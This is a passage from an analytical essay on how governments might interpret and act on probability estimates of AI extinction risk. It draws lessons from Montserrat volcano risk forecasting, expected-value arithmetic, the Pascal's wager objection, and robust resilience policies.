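On Montserrat, scientists also checked the forecasts afterwards. A panel, which later became a formal committee, kept updating the assessment and published its full technical reasoning. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned life-threatening events, 83% did better than an uninformed baseline. The volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Beating an uninformed baseline isn't a demanding standard, but nobody can yet apply even this one to forecasts of AI extinction.

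The numbers' influence on the authorities is less clear. Aspinall and Wadge say that few, if any, changes to the zone boundaries can be traced to specific scientific advice, partly because officials never formally told the committee their reasons. Most changes were consistent with the scientists' estimates, but officials had no fixed level of risk at which they would order an evacuation.

An organiser could probably identify some overconfident AI researchers by asking them test questions about, say, the cost of training models or the number of security incidents. Colson and Cooke warn, however, that expert judgement is unsuitable where a field has no relevant expertise or related measurements, such as the behaviour of a god. An ideal subject is how poisonous a new substance is to humans, because scientists could measure this in theory and may already have tested it on animals. Colson and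 Cooke also cite the view that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

There are fewer measurements related to extinction from AI than to the poison, and whether extinction happens depends heavily on what people do. Even the volcanologists had the most trouble with the largest eruptions, because Montserrat had no record of any. But they had an advantage in persuading the public, because nobody on the island could reasonably deny the volcano was dangerous.

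### How a 15% risk can sound optimistic

Even a well-tested number can mislead an official who doesn't know whether it is large. Lina Khan described 15% as optimistic, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the figure bewildered experts. It is low compared with Yampolskiy's 99.99%, and it leaves an 85% chance of no catastrophe, but it is enormous compared with the risks of death that governments usually regulate.

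Baxter and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of confusion on Montserrat. They reported each person's risk in broad bands taken from a scale published by the Chief Medical Officer of England and Wales:

| Annual risk of death | Label | How people might regard it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Tolerable for a limited time, in return for an important benefit |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Moderate | Marginally tolerable in exceptional circumstances |
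| Above 1 in 100 | High | More than most people would be comfortable with |

If Khan's 15% were the chance of everyone dying within ten years, it would be about 1.6% a year, which is high on this scale. Over a century, it would be about 0.16% a year, which is moderate. Khan apparently gave no date, and some kinds of doom would leave people alive, so nobody can place the 15% exactly. An official using the scale would at least know to ask what period the estimate covers and whether it refers to extinction.

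Narayanan and Kapoor prefer warnings in words, partly because most people sort very large or very small numbers into vague categories. Another remedy, suggested by the Montserrat scale, is to agree on the categories first. This would make an estimate easier to understand but no more accurate.

### When a hundredfold difference matters

Narayanan and Kapoor ask why it matters whether policymakers believe the risk is 1% or 0.01%, since both seem low. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a billion people. The expected number of deaths is:

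- at 1%: 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million
- at 0.01%: 1 billion × 0.0001 = 100,000

A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save an expected one million lives if the risk is 1%, but only 10,000 if it is 0.01%. At £2 million a life, the measure would be worth up to £2 trillion in the first case and £20 billion in the second.

| Cost of the measure | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|
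| £5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| £200 billion | Yes | No |
| £5 trillion | No | No |

The probability changes the decision only at £200 billion, where supporters of the measure have to show that the risk is above 0.1%.

This assumes that the measure would reduce the risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make it worse, because many products would then depend on the same model and share its flaws, and only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for safety work. Suppose the government thinks a restriction has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. The expected reduction falls to 2%, so the restriction is worth only £400 billion at the higher probability and £4 billion at the lower one.

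If a restriction on AI is equally likely to help or harm, its expected benefit is zero whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 0.01%. In that case, a government would learn more by studying whether the restriction works than by spending years trying to find out which probability is right.

### The Pascal's wager objection

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about extinction, which include both the deaths of everyone alive and the loss of everyone who might have lived in the future.

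Suppose there could be a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future people. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of a million lives, ten times as many as a 0.01% chance of a billion deaths. By this reasoning, if the possible future population is large enough, preventing extinction comes before everything else, however small the probability. The same reasoning can be used against any proposed remedy. An opponent of a restriction on AI could claim that the restriction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, perhaps by delaying a technology that would have saved us, and nobody could disprove this.

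This is a good objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to someone who believes the risk is 10%. A reader of AI as Normal Technology points out that Yudkowsky, for one, thinks the risk is very high. The same reader notes that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power station to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking, so small probabilities can matter without any appeal to infinity. The £2 trillion figure above also comes from a 1% risk to a billion people and leaves out future generations.

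Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk of a non-existential catastrophe would justify drastic measures if the figure were sound, but argue that a figure with such large consequences needs a method to support it. Their case against acting on the 10% figure therefore still depends on the claim that it is a guess, and Pascal's wager adds little to that case.

AI as Normal Technology doesn't object to expected-value calculations in general. An October 2026 essay there says they are very good at showing how poorly governments prepare for pandemics. A 2019 international report warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year.

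### Policies that don't depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their 2025 essay recommends measures such as:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, including the free press
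- hiring more technical experts in government and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent
- building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers
- encouraging software developers to use AI to defend against cyberattacks

Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something much more dangerous. In an October 2026 essay, they argue that governments have neglected even the well-understood risks. Since the 2009 flu, at least 11 panels and commissions have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because hardly anyone models catastrophic failures of the internet. The insurance market Lloyd's doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks.

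They also complain that hacking by AI agents in the summer of 2026 got far less attention than Coxon's resignation and warning of extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025) had similarly complained in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who already work on making systems safe.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* takes the opposite view. It gives the example of a woman who warns the world about an approaching asteroid and, between appearances, posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has good reason to avoid this, much more than someone who puts the risk at 0.01%. So even the choice between a narrow and a broad safety agenda depends partly on the probability of extinction.

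In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation to work on the broader agenda. They expect AI to keep improving quickly. They see alignment as one of many defences that society needs, and call resilience the most neglected.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals are not robust in this sense, as they admit in their 2025 essay. Open models, more competition between AI companies and multiple regulators might all help if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. A government that encourages open models is therefore betting that superintelligence is unlikely,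 or at least that the government will get a warning in time.

The measures that help in every case may also be too weak. Suppose a resilience programme costs £5 billion and cuts the risk of a billion deaths by a twentieth, while halting the development of the most advanced AI costs £5 trillion and cuts that risk by half. If the government will pay £2 million to save a life, the programme is worthwhile even if the risk is 0.01%, but the halt is worthwhile only if the risk is at least about 0.5%.

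If the risk is 10%, the programme lowers it only to 9.5%, which still means 95 million expected deaths. A government that funds the programme but rejects the halt acts as though the risk is below about 0.5%, unless it has another reason, such as doubt that the halt would work. The programme is a sensible first step at any of these probabilities, but a government still needs a view about the risk to decide whether to do more.

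### Forecasts that assume someone will act

A low forecast can't show that safeguards are unnecessary if the forecaster expects governments to adopt them, just as a near-zero chance of an asteroid impact is no reason to cancel the mission that will deflect the asteroid.

With AI, the assumption is harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that governments will impose effective safeguards. The forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall forecast is:

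0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

A minister who sees only the 1.1% may decide that safeguards aren't worth adopting. If other governments reason the same way, the risk becomes 10%. If the forecaster had been 99% sure that governments would adopt safeguards, the published figure would have been about 0.2%, and safeguards would have looked even less necessary.

On Montserrat, Baxter and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a separate estimate for each policy. These were the chances of deaths within six months:

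| Where people live | One or more deaths | Ten or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1–1.5% |
| Nobody in the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |

Officials could see that strictly enforcing the existing zone would make it about 25 times less likely that anyone would die. They could also see that moving everyone farther north would roughly halve the remaining risk, and weigh that against the disruption. They could not have learned the size of either reduction from a single forecast of what would probably happen on the island.

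Forecasters could give separate estimates for different AI laws. LEAP has already asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress, but a government can't simply choose how fast AI progresses. It would need estimates for actions it can take, such as requiring licences.

Even then, the wording would matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and a licensing law would halve the risk in both cases, from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.5%. Governments are much more likely to pass the law if they see signs of danger, so they pass it in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. The forecasts would be:

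- if governments pass the law: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.5% ≈ 9%
- if they don't: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% ≈ 3%

A law that always halves the risk of extinction can seem to triple it, because forecasters would take its passage as evidence that AI was dangerous. To estimate the law's effect, an organiser has to ask forecasters to compare the risk with and without it, assuming the same AI systems and the same evidence. Baxter and colleagues could make that comparison easily, because moving people north had no effect on the volcano.
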